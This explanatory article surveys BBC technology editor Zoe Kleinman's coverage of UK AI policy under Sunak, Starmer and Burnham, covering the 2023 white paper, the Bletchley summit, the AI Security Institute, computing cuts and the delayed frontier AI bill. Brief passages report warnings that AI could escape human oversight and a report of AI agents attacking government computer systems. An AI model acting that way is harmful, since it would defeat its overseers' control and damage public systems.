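# Zoe Kleinman's reporting on UK government AI policy under Sunak and Starmer

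## Kleinman's role at the BBC and the Sunak government's AI policy

Zoe Kleinman is a British journalist and the BBC's technology editor. In that post she has covered the artificial intelligence (AI) policies of Rishi Sunak's Conservative government (October 2022 to July 2024) and Keir Starmer's Labour government, which replaced it. Sunak's ministers published a policy on AI regulation, hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded a public body to test the most capable models. Starmer's government put growth first, delayed a promised AI law and had a long dispute with the creative industries over copyright.

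Kleinman joined the BBC in 2003 as a web producer and features editor, according to the encyclopedia entry *Zoe Kleinman*. She became technology editor in September 2021. Ahmed (2021), in *BBC News appoints Kleinman tech editor*, listed her earlier jobs at the BBC, including technology reporter and radio presenter, and her subjects, which ranged from cybersecurity to video games. The AI Speakers Agency's *Zoe Kleinman* credits her with leading the BBC's coverage of the 2023 summit, though the agency markets her as a speaker and has an incentive to present her record favourably.

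An "editor" of this kind at the BBC is a senior specialist who reports and explains on air. The BBC's royal charter requires it to provide impartial news, and its editorial guidelines allow journalists to offer professional judgements grounded in evidence but bar them from airing personal opinions on disputed public policy. Kleinman can therefore write that the prime minister probably won't legislate, or that a promise looks hard to keep, but she can't write that he ought to legislate, as a newspaper columnist could. Judgement and opinion are harder to tell apart when she speaks without a script. Many BBC pages also carry more than one name or none, so it matters whose judgement a given sentence expresses.

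### The March 2023 white paper

A white paper is a non-binding document in which a UK government sets out policy before legislating, or instead of legislating. A bill is a draft law, and it normally takes effect only after the House of Commons and the House of Lords have agreed its text and the monarch has assented. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created that February, was responsible for AI policy.

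On 29 March 2023, Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* to Parliament. It set out five principles. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust. They should also be suitably transparent and explainable, so that people can learn when an organisation is using AI and how it reaches its results. The other three principles were fairness, clear accountability for what a system does, and "contestability and redress", which would let a person harmed by an AI decision challenge it.

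Existing regulators would each apply these principles in their own field. The data protection regulator, for example, would apply them to personal data, and the medicines regulator to medical software. Ministers wanted regulators to focus on how a system was used rather than on the underlying technology, so that a chatbot handling queries for an online clothes shop would not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis.

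The government would not create a new AI regulator, because ministers thought one would confuse and conflict with existing regulators. It also would not legislate immediately, arguing that early legislation would burden companies and slow the state's response to a fast-moving technology. It expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators later to have "due regard" to the principles, but might drop this plan if the voluntary scheme worked. Some regulators had already told ministers that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles, and the government recorded this complaint in the white paper.

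In a box on risk assessment deep in the document, officials also promised a central team to watch for unlikely but high-impact threats, including existential risk from artificial general intelligence, the danger that would dominate Sunak's autumn. They put other matters out of scope, including access to computing power and the balance between the rights of content producers and AI developers.

### Sunak's turn to severe risks

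Sunak announced the summit in June 2023. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), hundreds of scientists and technology executives had by then signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and policymakers were in something like a panic.

Sunak spoke about the risks of AI at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023. That day his government released its first paper on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and drew on intelligence assessments to write it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) listed risks including chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said that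 in the most unlikely and extreme case, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told people not to lose sleep over this and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen.

Kleinman gave her view of the plan about a week before the summit, on a panel at Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs. She spoke unscripted and was franker than BBC copy tends to be. She described Sunak as "obsessed with AI" and thought him "absolutely right to be", since the technology was coming whether Britain took part or not. She conceded that the UK had no equivalent of Amazon's cloud business but said it had research and talent, and she called its attempt to act as an arbiter "very admirable". These comments came close to the limits of BBC impartiality because she was approving a prime minister's priority as well as explaining it, though she did not back any particular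 law.

She did not think inviting China was controversial, and said leaving it out would be "mad". She worried more that China would stay away, leaving a "cosy room" of American technology companies that already knew one another. She said the organisers should really invite Russia and North Korea too, but accepted that they never would.

Kleinman emphasised different harms from the summit's organisers. She considered existential threat "part of the story", but expected people to encounter more mundane problems first. Her examples were a person with no obvious way to challenge an AI tool's wrong decision, and a 14-year-old who had to prove that he had written his own essay after his school believed ChatGPT had written it. She worried even more about office work. Microsoft had just shown her its Copilot assistant, which drafted a presentation in 43 seconds, and she wondered what would be left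 for people who made presentations for a living. She expected new kinds of job to appear eventually, after a "very bumpy ride".

The first of those examples shows a weakness in the white paper. Ministers had made contestability one of their five principles, but they also said that the non-statutory scheme would create no new rights or routes to redress. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm would have only existing legal remedies.

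BBC News' *Can Rishi Sunak’s big summit save us from AI nightmare?* covered similar topics days later. The writer contrasted the summit's extreme scenarios with concerns about energy use, bias and jobs, and described a friend's marketing firm that had gone from five copywriters to one, who now checked ChatGPT's output. The copy in the BBC's own feed has no byline. The article quotes another speaker from the Chatham House panel, which might suggest that Kleinman wrote it, but the writer called China's invitation controversial, which differs from what she had said in person.

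### Bletchley Park and the AI Safety Institute

China attended the summit, which took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint statement, according to the UK government (2023) press release. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models through misuse or failures of control, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response. The declaration does not oblige any state or company to do anything specific, and the signatories also recommended that governments consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

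The second day was smaller. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies that recognised the importance of working together on testing models. China is not on the list, and nine of the ten companies were American or American-owned, which partly confirmed Kleinman's fear of a cosy gathering.

The body that would do Britain's share of the testing was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced at the Royal Society and launched on 2 November. Its founding mission, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team with £100m behind it. The institute kept the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while DSIT held on to the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British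 capabilities, as Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported. Sunak gave it a wide remit, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. He gave it no legal power to demand a model or to stop a release, so it depended on the goodwill of the developers. (Labour renamed it in 2025, and the AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office.)

No piece signed by Kleinman alone on the speech, the declaration or the institute's launch has surfaced.

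The Sunak government linked AI innovation to safety in both spring and autumn 2023, rather than switching from one to the other. In March, ministers argued that people would not adopt AI they did not trust, and that trust required the state to deal with the risks. In October, Sunak argued that a country that led on safe AI would attract the jobs and investment. In the same speech, he still spoke of a presumption in favour of innovation and promised almost a billion pounds for a supercomputer, part of a computing programme that Labour later cut. His position on legislation had not changed.

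The March white paper told regulators to look at uses of AI rather than the technology itself, whereas the institute examined the models, ideally before anyone used them. The institute's approach fits poorly with the white paper's, because a model that could help someone build a weapon is a concern in every sector and falls to no single regulator. Officials had acknowledged this gap in the white paper's passage on central risk assessment, and the institute partly filled it, though with expertise rather than legal powers.

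### The conversation with Elon Musk

Sunak interviewed Elon Musk for 50 minutes before an audience of business leaders at Lancaster House in London on the evening of 2 November. The next day, the BBC published a written report, "Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will put an end to work", credited jointly to Zoe Kleinman and Sean Seddon. A separate BBC News video page, *There will come a point when no job is needed*, has no byline.

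That unsigned page describes most plainly how Downing Street ran the evening, which it calls a "highly regulated event". Television cameras were not allowed in, and the prime minister's office released its own footage. Guests from the technology industry could ask questions, but the journalists present could not. The Irish News' *AI will mean no work if not wanted* (2023) also reported that nobody had filmed the event independently. The restrictions mattered because Musk was an interested party. His company xAI was one of the ten in that day's statement on safety testing, and no reporter could ask either man about that.

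Musk's prediction about jobs made the headlines. ITV News' *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will bring a time* (2023) quotes him telling Sunak that a point would come "where no job is needed". He compared AI to a magic genie that grants every wish, and thought people might struggle to find meaning in life once they had one. The headline on Kleinman and Seddon's report is slightly stronger than his claim, which was that AI would end the need for work, and the Irish News headline is more accurate. The Independent went further than either, reporting that Sunak had "clashed" with Musk. The forecast embarrassed Sunak, who was under pressure from his own party to get more Britons into jobs. At Chatham House, Kleinman had raised a more immediate concern about what would happen to office workers in the next few years, while they still needed their wages.

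Musk also wanted an off switch for humanoid robots, which could chase a person anywhere and might one day receive a bad software update. He supported regulation, saying that it "will be annoying" but that people had learned from experience that having a referee is a good thing (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*).

### The case for binding rules

Many of Sunak's critics wanted a regulator with legal powers. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who shared the Chatham House panel with Kleinman, proposed that governments register the largest models and the computing power behind them, and license their developers. A regulator could then withdraw the licence if a system proved unsafe. Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, thought the summit's focus was too narrow and feared it would distract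 ministers from national regulation. She saw an obvious need for that regulation because existing regulators probably could not police the algorithms in their own fields. Jean Innes, who ran the Alan Turing Institute, mentioned a survey in which about 4,000 people in Britain put laws and regulations first among the things that would help them trust AI.

This criticism grew after the summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society groups called the event a "missed opportunity", partly because it had focused on speculative dangers over harms already under way. Ana Valdivia, an Oxford lecturer in AI and policy, said in comments published by the university that the summaries of the summit's round tables were strong evidence that the UK needed regulation. The Institute for Government, a think tank, was less critical, and pointed out that concrete announcements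 had been far from certain beforehand.

Sunak replied that encouraging innovation had historically served Britain well, and that it was "hard to regulate something if you don't fully understand it", as he put it in City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. The second argument is better, and the institute was a serious answer to it, because somebody had to learn how to test these systems before Parliament could write a sensible test into law. But the argument does not rule out Bengio's proposal for a short law of broad principles, with a regulator free to adapt the details as the science improved. Sunak's own speech also weakened his case, because he had said that companies were racing one another and should not be "marking their own homework", yet he then set up an institute whose tests they could refuse.

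Kleinman did not take a side. She told the Chatham House audience that regulation struggles to keep up with technology, citing the Online Safety Bill, which had taken so many years that circumstances had changed in the meantime. She also recalled that social media companies had promised to regulate themselves and "failed repeatedly". The first point partly supports Sunak's position, and the second supports his critics. She was most critical of the companies that now said they welcomed rules. She said they were lobbying constantly to shape any rules that came, and that set rules would let them answer later complaints by saying they had complied. She still thought they had to be included in the discussions because they knew what they were building.

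Sunak left office in July 2024 without introducing even the modest duty on regulators that his government had anticipated in its white paper. Labour had promised to go further by placing binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models.

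## Labour's computing cuts and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

At the start of August 2024, a month after Labour won the general election, the BBC revealed that ministers had shelved £1.3bn of technology spending that the Conservatives had promised less than a year before. Most of it, £800m, was for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, according to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The machine would have been able to do at least a billion billion calculations a second (one exaflop), and the university expected it to be 50 times faster than any computer in the country. The remaining £500m was for the AI Research Resource, a public scheme that funds computing power ("compute") for AI.

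Times Higher Education credited the BBC with breaking the story. The copy in the BBC's feed names only Graham Fraser, for "additional reporting", so it is unclear whether Kleinman or someone else at the BBC broke it.

### Was there ever any money?

DSIT told the BBC that the previous government had promised the £1.3bn but never allocated it in the department's budget. It called the cut one of the "difficult and necessary" decisions Labour faced because of billions of pounds of unfunded commitments. Andrew Griffith, the Conservatives' shadow science secretary, replied that officials had expected DSIT to underspend that year's budget when Sunak called the election.

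Both statements can be true, since one year's surplus would not have paid for a machine that takes several years to build and run. Griffith therefore did not really answer DSIT's main point, but he did show that the department was not as short of cash as its statement implied. The university had relied on the promise and spent £31m on a building for the computer. Its principal, Peter Mathieson, urgently sought a meeting with Peter Kyle, Labour's science and technology secretary.

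Kyle was unapologetic, telling a parliamentary committee in November 2024 that the project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had set aside no funds for it, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). An unnamed government source had already given the Financial Times a different reason, which The Herald repeated: the machine made "little strategic sense" because it was meant for traditional work such as scientific simulation rather than AI. If money was the only problem, Labour might have been expected to look for it, but the source suggested that ministers did not much want the computer anyway.

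Labour's cuts spared a separate £300m already in place for public compute through the AI Research Resource, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. Much of the industry was still angry about the cuts. Chris van der Kuyl, a Scottish technology businessman, called the decision "idiotic", and Sue Daley of the trade body techUK said Britain would lose out to its competitors unless ministers quickly made new proposals.

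In January 2025 ministers first extended the life of Archer2, Edinburgh's existing national supercomputer, to November 2026. Later that year the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, confirmed up to £750m for a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh, £50m less than the Conservatives had promised. Labour's strategic objection had not lasted long. Even the adviser Labour chose to plan its AI policy thought there was a "well-established case" for powerful computers for work other than AI, including an exascale one, and he urged the government to decide as soon as possible.

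### What the plan contained

That adviser was Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who had helped organise the Bletchley Park summit. DSIT had asked him for a plan about a week before the BBC published its story, so ministers were shelving computing projects while commissioning advice on how much computing power the country needed. The UK government published his 50 recommendations on 13 January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*.

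His first concern was infrastructure. He proposed "AI Growth Zones", preferably in post-industrial towns and other places with spare energy capacity, where data centre developers would get faster planning decisions and quicker access to clean power. Ministers chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, for the first zone. They wanted a private partner to build a data centre there with 100 megawatts of capacity, and perhaps 500 later.

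Clifford also wanted the AI Research Resource to grow at least twentyfold by 2030, which would not require twenty times the money because chips keep improving. He expected publicly controlled compute to remain the smallest part of what the country used. Private data centres in Britain and agreements with friendly countries would supply the rest. The state's machines would serve academics and start-ups, and keep critical services running if the market failed.

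A National Data Library would make public datasets available to researchers and companies, starting with at least five high-value ones. Government departments were to look for promising AI tools, test them in small pilots and expand the successful ones nationwide. In his last section, on ownership, Clifford argued that Britain should be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", with national champions at the frontier and a state willing to intervene on their behalf, much as Japan's industry ministry had done in the 1960s.

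The BBC's main report that day, *The UK plans to 'unleash AI' to boost growth*, by McMahon, Kleinman and Edwards, covered the zones, the new computing capacity and the uses that ministers hoped voters would notice, such as cameras that spot potholes and software that plans lessons. It pointed out that the promised supercomputer was a change of strategy after the cut at Edinburgh. The website Basic Income Today reposted the article with all three bylines, but the text doesn't show who wrote which part, so its judgements can't be attributed to Kleinman alone.

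The reporters wrote that the 50 recommendations "are now being implemented", which was a slight overstatement. In the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), ministers only "partially" agreed to two of them, on a British media dataset for training AI and on visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. They agreed to many of the others but promised to publish details later.

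McMahon and her colleagues were more sceptical about cost, asking how much time and money the vision would take when government borrowing costs were a worry and the pound had fallen to a recent low. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, told the BBC that the plan needed a lot of investment up front and that ministers would have to be "in it for the long-term". The government was also relying on an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year if the country embraced it fully. The reporters noted that the fund expected the gains to come gradually.

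They also doubted the technology. AI systems can make things up or discriminate against groups of people, and Apple was then facing calls to withdraw an iPhone feature that had produced false news alerts. A civil servant using AI to summarise a benefits claim could get the same kind of error, with worse results for the claimant.

### Safety in Labour's plan

In their report, McMahon and colleagues compared the two governments. They recalled Sunak's warnings about weapons, terrorism and loss of control, and wrote that his emphasis on safety "seems largely absent in this new plan", which focused instead on opportunities, growth and innovation.

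Taken literally, this is too strong. Clifford gave a whole section to regulation, safety and assurance (checking that an AI system works as claimed). He told ministers to keep funding and expanding the AI Safety Institute's research, and thought it "essential to act quickly" to clarify how the state would regulate frontier models. He also wanted more money for regulators' AI skills and for new assurance tools. Ministers went further in their response. They promised to consult on legislation to protect the public from critical risks from the next generation of the most powerful models, and said they intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. Sunak had offered neither. The BBC's three reporters didn't mention the institute or the proposed law, which were the strongest evidence against their comparison.

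But they were writing about emphasis, and they were largely right about that. Of the eight recommendations in Clifford's safety section, only the two supporting the institute and assurance are mainly about safety. Most of the others aim to help AI companies, for example by reforming copyright or making regulators report each year on how they had enabled innovation. In that section, Clifford named none of the dangers on Sunak's list. He even suggested a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" than existing regulators, which could license trials of AI products and override a sector's rules. His first guiding principle for the whole plan was to be on the side of innovators.

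Ministers wanted people to notice how the plan differed from Sunak's approach. The UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) described it as a "marked move from the previous government's approach" and said "blockers" had controlled public debate for too long. Kyle said Britain had been a curious and often cautious bystander. It would have been odd for the BBC to report the launch without mentioning the change. But Sunak had also favoured innovation, and he and Starmer differed less than either party liked to suggest.

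Pat McFadden, a Cabinet Office minister, came closest to a reply. He told the BBC that "we've got to have an eye on safety as well as opportunity", then said that if a country opted out, AI would just be developed elsewhere. He was answering a question about unreliable products, after the trouble with Apple's alerts. Sunak had been preoccupied with a different kind of safety, and an assurance market that catches a faulty hospital scanner will do little about a model that can help someone make a pathogen. McFadden's remark is therefore only weak evidence that Labour had kept Sunak's priorities.

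### The £14bn and the 13,250 jobs

Ministers launched the plan with a large number attached. Three companies had committed £14bn and 13,250 jobs, they said, and the BBC passed on both figures with an attribution to the government. One company, Vantage Data Centers, accounted for most of each. Two days later DSIT gave more detail in the UK government's *UK AI sector attracts £200 million a day in private investment*, and the combined figures look like this:

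| Company | Investment | Jobs counted | Kind of job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vantage Data Centers | Over £12bn | 11,500 | Over 10,000 in construction over a decade, over 1,500 operating data centres |
| Nscale | $2.5bn (about £2bn) | 750 | Construction of a data centre in Loughton, Essex |
| Kyndryl | No figure given | Up to 1,000 | AI-related work in Liverpool over three years |

The jobs add up to exactly 13,250, which suggests that officials counted Nscale's temporary construction jobs but left out the 250 permanent ones it promised. About four-fifths of the total were construction jobs. With Nscale's omitted posts included, the three companies were offering roughly 2,750 permanent jobs. According to a note at the foot of the press release, part of Vantage's investment still depended on planning permission and grid connections.

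DSIT also claimed that the plan had "prompted" the £14bn. That is hard to believe, because ministers announced the companies' commitments on the morning the plan came out. The companies may well have expected friendlier policy, but they made their commitments before Clifford's recommendations were published. Vantage was already working on a large campus in Wales, and the launch press release described its new spending as a continued expansion. The release also gave figures for each company, so the BBC could have reported Vantage's share on the first day and shown readers that the headline total came mainly from one developer's building programme.

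### What Labour delivered

By January 2026 the government counted 38 of the 50 actions as met. In the UK government's one-year update on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, listed five growth zones, in Oxfordshire, north and south Wales, north-east England and Lanarkshire. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol had been running since July 2025. AI was helping to read a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, and a new Sovereign AI Unit had up to £500m to support British companies. The National Data Library had over £100m, and the renamed AI Security Institute had £240m.

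The record on compute is good, though Sunak deserves part of the credit. Public AI capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025, according to a UK government infographic published alongside the update. Most of that rise came from Isambard-AI, which the Conservatives had funded from the £300m that Labour kept. Ministers had committed £2bn to a 2030 target of 420 exaflops, twenty times the 2025 figure, so the harder part was still to come.

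Independent readers were less impressed by the score of 38. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded it "a solid C", or perhaps a B minus, and calculated that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, complained that ministers were measuring activity, and that by this standard Britain would be leading the world. The growth zones support his criticism, because officials could tick off a zone once they had designated it. They acknowledged in the same update that they still had to move the zones "from designation to delivery". They did not mention the frontier AI legislation that they had promised a year earlier to consult on.

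Ministers credited the five zones with £28.2bn of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. They had announced up to £20bn for the north-east alone in September 2025. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that DSIT, answering a freedom of information request from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, described that sum as an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. No company had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region also had planning permission six months before ministers created the zone. EuropeanPowell, a pseudonymous blogger and long-standing critic of such zones, advised on the campaign group's report, so the two are not independent sources. But DSIT itself called the sum an estimate, and if the £28.2bn includes the north-east estimate, a large part of the total was never pledged.

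That report, Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, came out in October 2026 and deals mainly with access to ministers. Between July 2024 and June 2026, 84% of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met no environmental organisations and two community groups, both after deciding to put a zone in the group's area. The government had held no national consultation on the zones and published no national assessment of their environmental effects. Spotlight on Corruption wants a moratorium on new AI data centres, but its figures on meetings fall well short of justifying one by themselves. Its complaint about consultation is stronger, since Germany, Canada and Ireland all consulted the public on their data centre strategies.

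Some of the building has gone ahead under Andy Burnham's government. In August 2026 ministers announced £300m for the Lanarkshire zone, where the American computer company Dell was setting up a Scottish base (Cabinet Office, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026). Such deals bring data centres to Britain without reducing its dependence on foreign technology. In the BBC's report of January 2025, Kyle admitted that Britain had no cutting-edge AI companies of its own and gave DeepMind, founded in London and now owned by Google, as an example of what it had lost. Tim Flagg of UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, complained in the same report that the plan focused too much on big technology firms.

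Koopman (2026) reported in *Resilience or reliance* that British technology executives asked Burnham in September 2026 to spend more than £20bn on sovereign AI infrastructure. That is about ten times what Starmer's government had committed to public compute. A month later the new chancellor, John Healey, offered far less: an extra £60m for investment in British AI companies, £120m more for the AI Security Institute and a new laboratory to detect biological threats. He presented the package as a way to cut Britain's dependence on other countries. But the laboratory will run partly on up to £200m of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

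## The Paris declaration, the AI Security Institute and the delayed AI bill

When ministers accepted most of Clifford's plan in January 2025, they also promised to consult on a law for the most powerful AI models and to give the AI Safety Institute a legal footing. Within two months they had refused to sign an international declaration on AI and renamed the institute, and observers expected them to delay the law. No article under Kleinman's sole byline has been found on any of the three decisions, and it is unclear whether she shared the byline on the BBC's report of the refusal.

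### The refusal in Paris

The Bletchley summit was the first of a series. Britain co-chaired the second, in South Korea in May 2024, where the big AI developers promised to adopt safety frameworks for their frontier models. Those promises were voluntary, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an academic history of British AI regulation. France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

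*UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) reported that 58 countries signed the closing declaration, along with the European Union and the African Union. China signed, although it had declined to sign at the earlier summit in South Korea. Britain and the United States refused. The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025). The full text also commits them to serving the public interest and narrowing the digital divide between countries (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

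Downing Street said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security. It denied following Washington's lead, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The minister responsible for AI was vaguer, telling Figueiredo and Hersey that there were parts of the agreement "we didn't quite agree with".

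The Americans gave no formal reason, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that his government was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons": Britain found the text too vague, while the Trump administration wanted to avoid "overly precautionary" regulation.

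Britain's complaint about clarity is hard to take at face value, because it had hosted the Bletchley summit and signed a declaration there that didn't oblige anyone to do anything specific. The complaint about security is more believable. The Bletchley signatories had warned of catastrophic harm from frontier models, while the Paris text dealt largely with access and sustainability. Kyle's next announcement, three days later, was also about security. This doesn't rule out American influence, since Britain could have disliked the text and also known that rejecting it would please the United States.

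Critics attacked the decision at once. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, said ministers risked "undercutting" Britain's "hard-won credibility" as a leader on trustworthy AI, according to the charity's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). He worried mainly about AI-generated misinformation, which he thought the government was letting technology companies define and label for themselves. The trade body UKAI, which had criticised the Action Plan a month earlier for favouring big technology firms, supported the refusal.

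Dudfield's prediction is hard to test, but any damage seems to have been limited. By late 2026 Britain was offering other governments help from its AI Security Institute and planning to pursue an international agreement on AI safety as president of the G20. The presidency rotates, so holding it doesn't show that other countries hold Britain in special esteem.

### From safety to security

Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crime and security. Among other early work, the team would study the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess frontier models, and draw on the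 National Cyber Security Centre's expertise.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) set out the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open (anyone can download and run them) or closed (the developer keeps control). The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He said DSIT was dealing with those through other programmes, including its work on assurance and a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

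He insisted that this was barely a change. He said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and in his written statement to Parliament, titled "AI Security Institute", that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that it had concentrated on security from the start.

This is only partly right. Sunak had explicitly included bias and misinformation in the institute's remit, and Kyle would have had little reason to announce that its staff would not look at them in future if they had never done so. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia,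 the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether anyone else in government would deal with such harms. Kyle's letter named two programmes, a funding competition and support for an assurance industry, but these are poor substitutes for a public body with its own researchers.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research body, had a different objection. Khlaaf (2025) thought the defence partnership meant that the British government was turning to the military use of frontier models, which have cyber vulnerabilities and can leak sensitive training data to an adversary. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to unsafe systems being declared safe, and wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. On the day of the renaming, ministers also announced an agreement between the government's Sovereign AI unit and Anthropic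 to explore uses of the company's Claude assistant in public services. The institute did not make the agreement, but ministers were promoting a company's products while government scientists tested them.

The institute's advice to the government in late 2026 suggests that it was still attending to the broader dangers of AI, though some critics had expected it to neglect them and focus on criminals and hostile states. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November, briefed the prime minister on the growing risks, and Burnham read parts of it to MPs the next day. The two directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it.

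The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) says they also reported "significant limitations" in current safety methods and had no reliable proof that those methods would work on more powerful systems. Loss of control was the most extreme danger on Sunak's list in 2023. Kyle had allowed for it in his letter to Onwurah, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He was therefore right that work on extreme risks would continue, though Birtwistle was also right that bias was no longer a focus.

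### The bill, from the King's Speech to Kendall

Renaming the institute gave it no legal power over developers. The frontier AI bill was supposed to do that. In February 2024, when Labour was in opposition, Kyle had described a statutory code that would require AI companies to share test data with the government, tell ministers when they planned to build a system above a certain level of capability, and carry out safety tests with independent oversight. Labour's manifesto that summer was less detailed but still promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

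The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation, followed on 17 July 2024. The King said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements" on developers of the most powerful models. Deniston, Edwards and Bond noted in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* that journalists had expected an AI bill, but it was not among the many bills the speech named. Ministers also did not explain what the requirements would be.

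By March 2025 lawyers and MPs expected a delay. Most observers assumed the reason given in the title of Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). Jackson's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (2025) reported that Onwurah also suspected ministers wanted to move closer to the Trump administration, and that she warned they might push aside a law requiring safety tests.

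In June 2025 the Guardian reported that the AI bill would be delayed by at least a year. Ministers had planned a short bill on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They now wanted a wider one covering safety and copyright, which would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which might come in May 2026, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* pointed out that the government had still not published the consultation when Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. Kyle had said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

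On 3 December 2025, Kendall told parliamentarians that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the session due to start in mid-2026, and that the government would concentrate on narrower problems such as protecting children online (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*). Six months earlier, ministers had dropped the narrow bill they first promised in favour of a broad one. The narrower laws they now planned did not include that original bill.

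The AI legislation that Kendall did promote would help companies. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* on 8 June 2026, Kendall (2026) said a Regulating for Growth Bill would provide for an "AI Growth Lab", where companies from across the economy could test AI products. This resembles Clifford's idea of a central body to license trials. She accepted that AI carried "real risks" but dismissed calls to pause its development because she thought a pause would leave the technology to countries with other values. She did not mention a law on frontier models. A pause is much more drastic than the law in Labour's manifesto, so her argument against a pause is no reason to abandon that law.

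### Burnham's principles

Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer by 22 July 2026, when members of the House of Lords questioned the new government about its decision to disband DSIT (Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Burnham gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet. Pressure to legislate grew in early autumn. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly, and AI agents built by American companies reportedly attacked government computer systems in Australia, Canada and the United States.

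At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that could outmanoeuvre human control. The country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, he said, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

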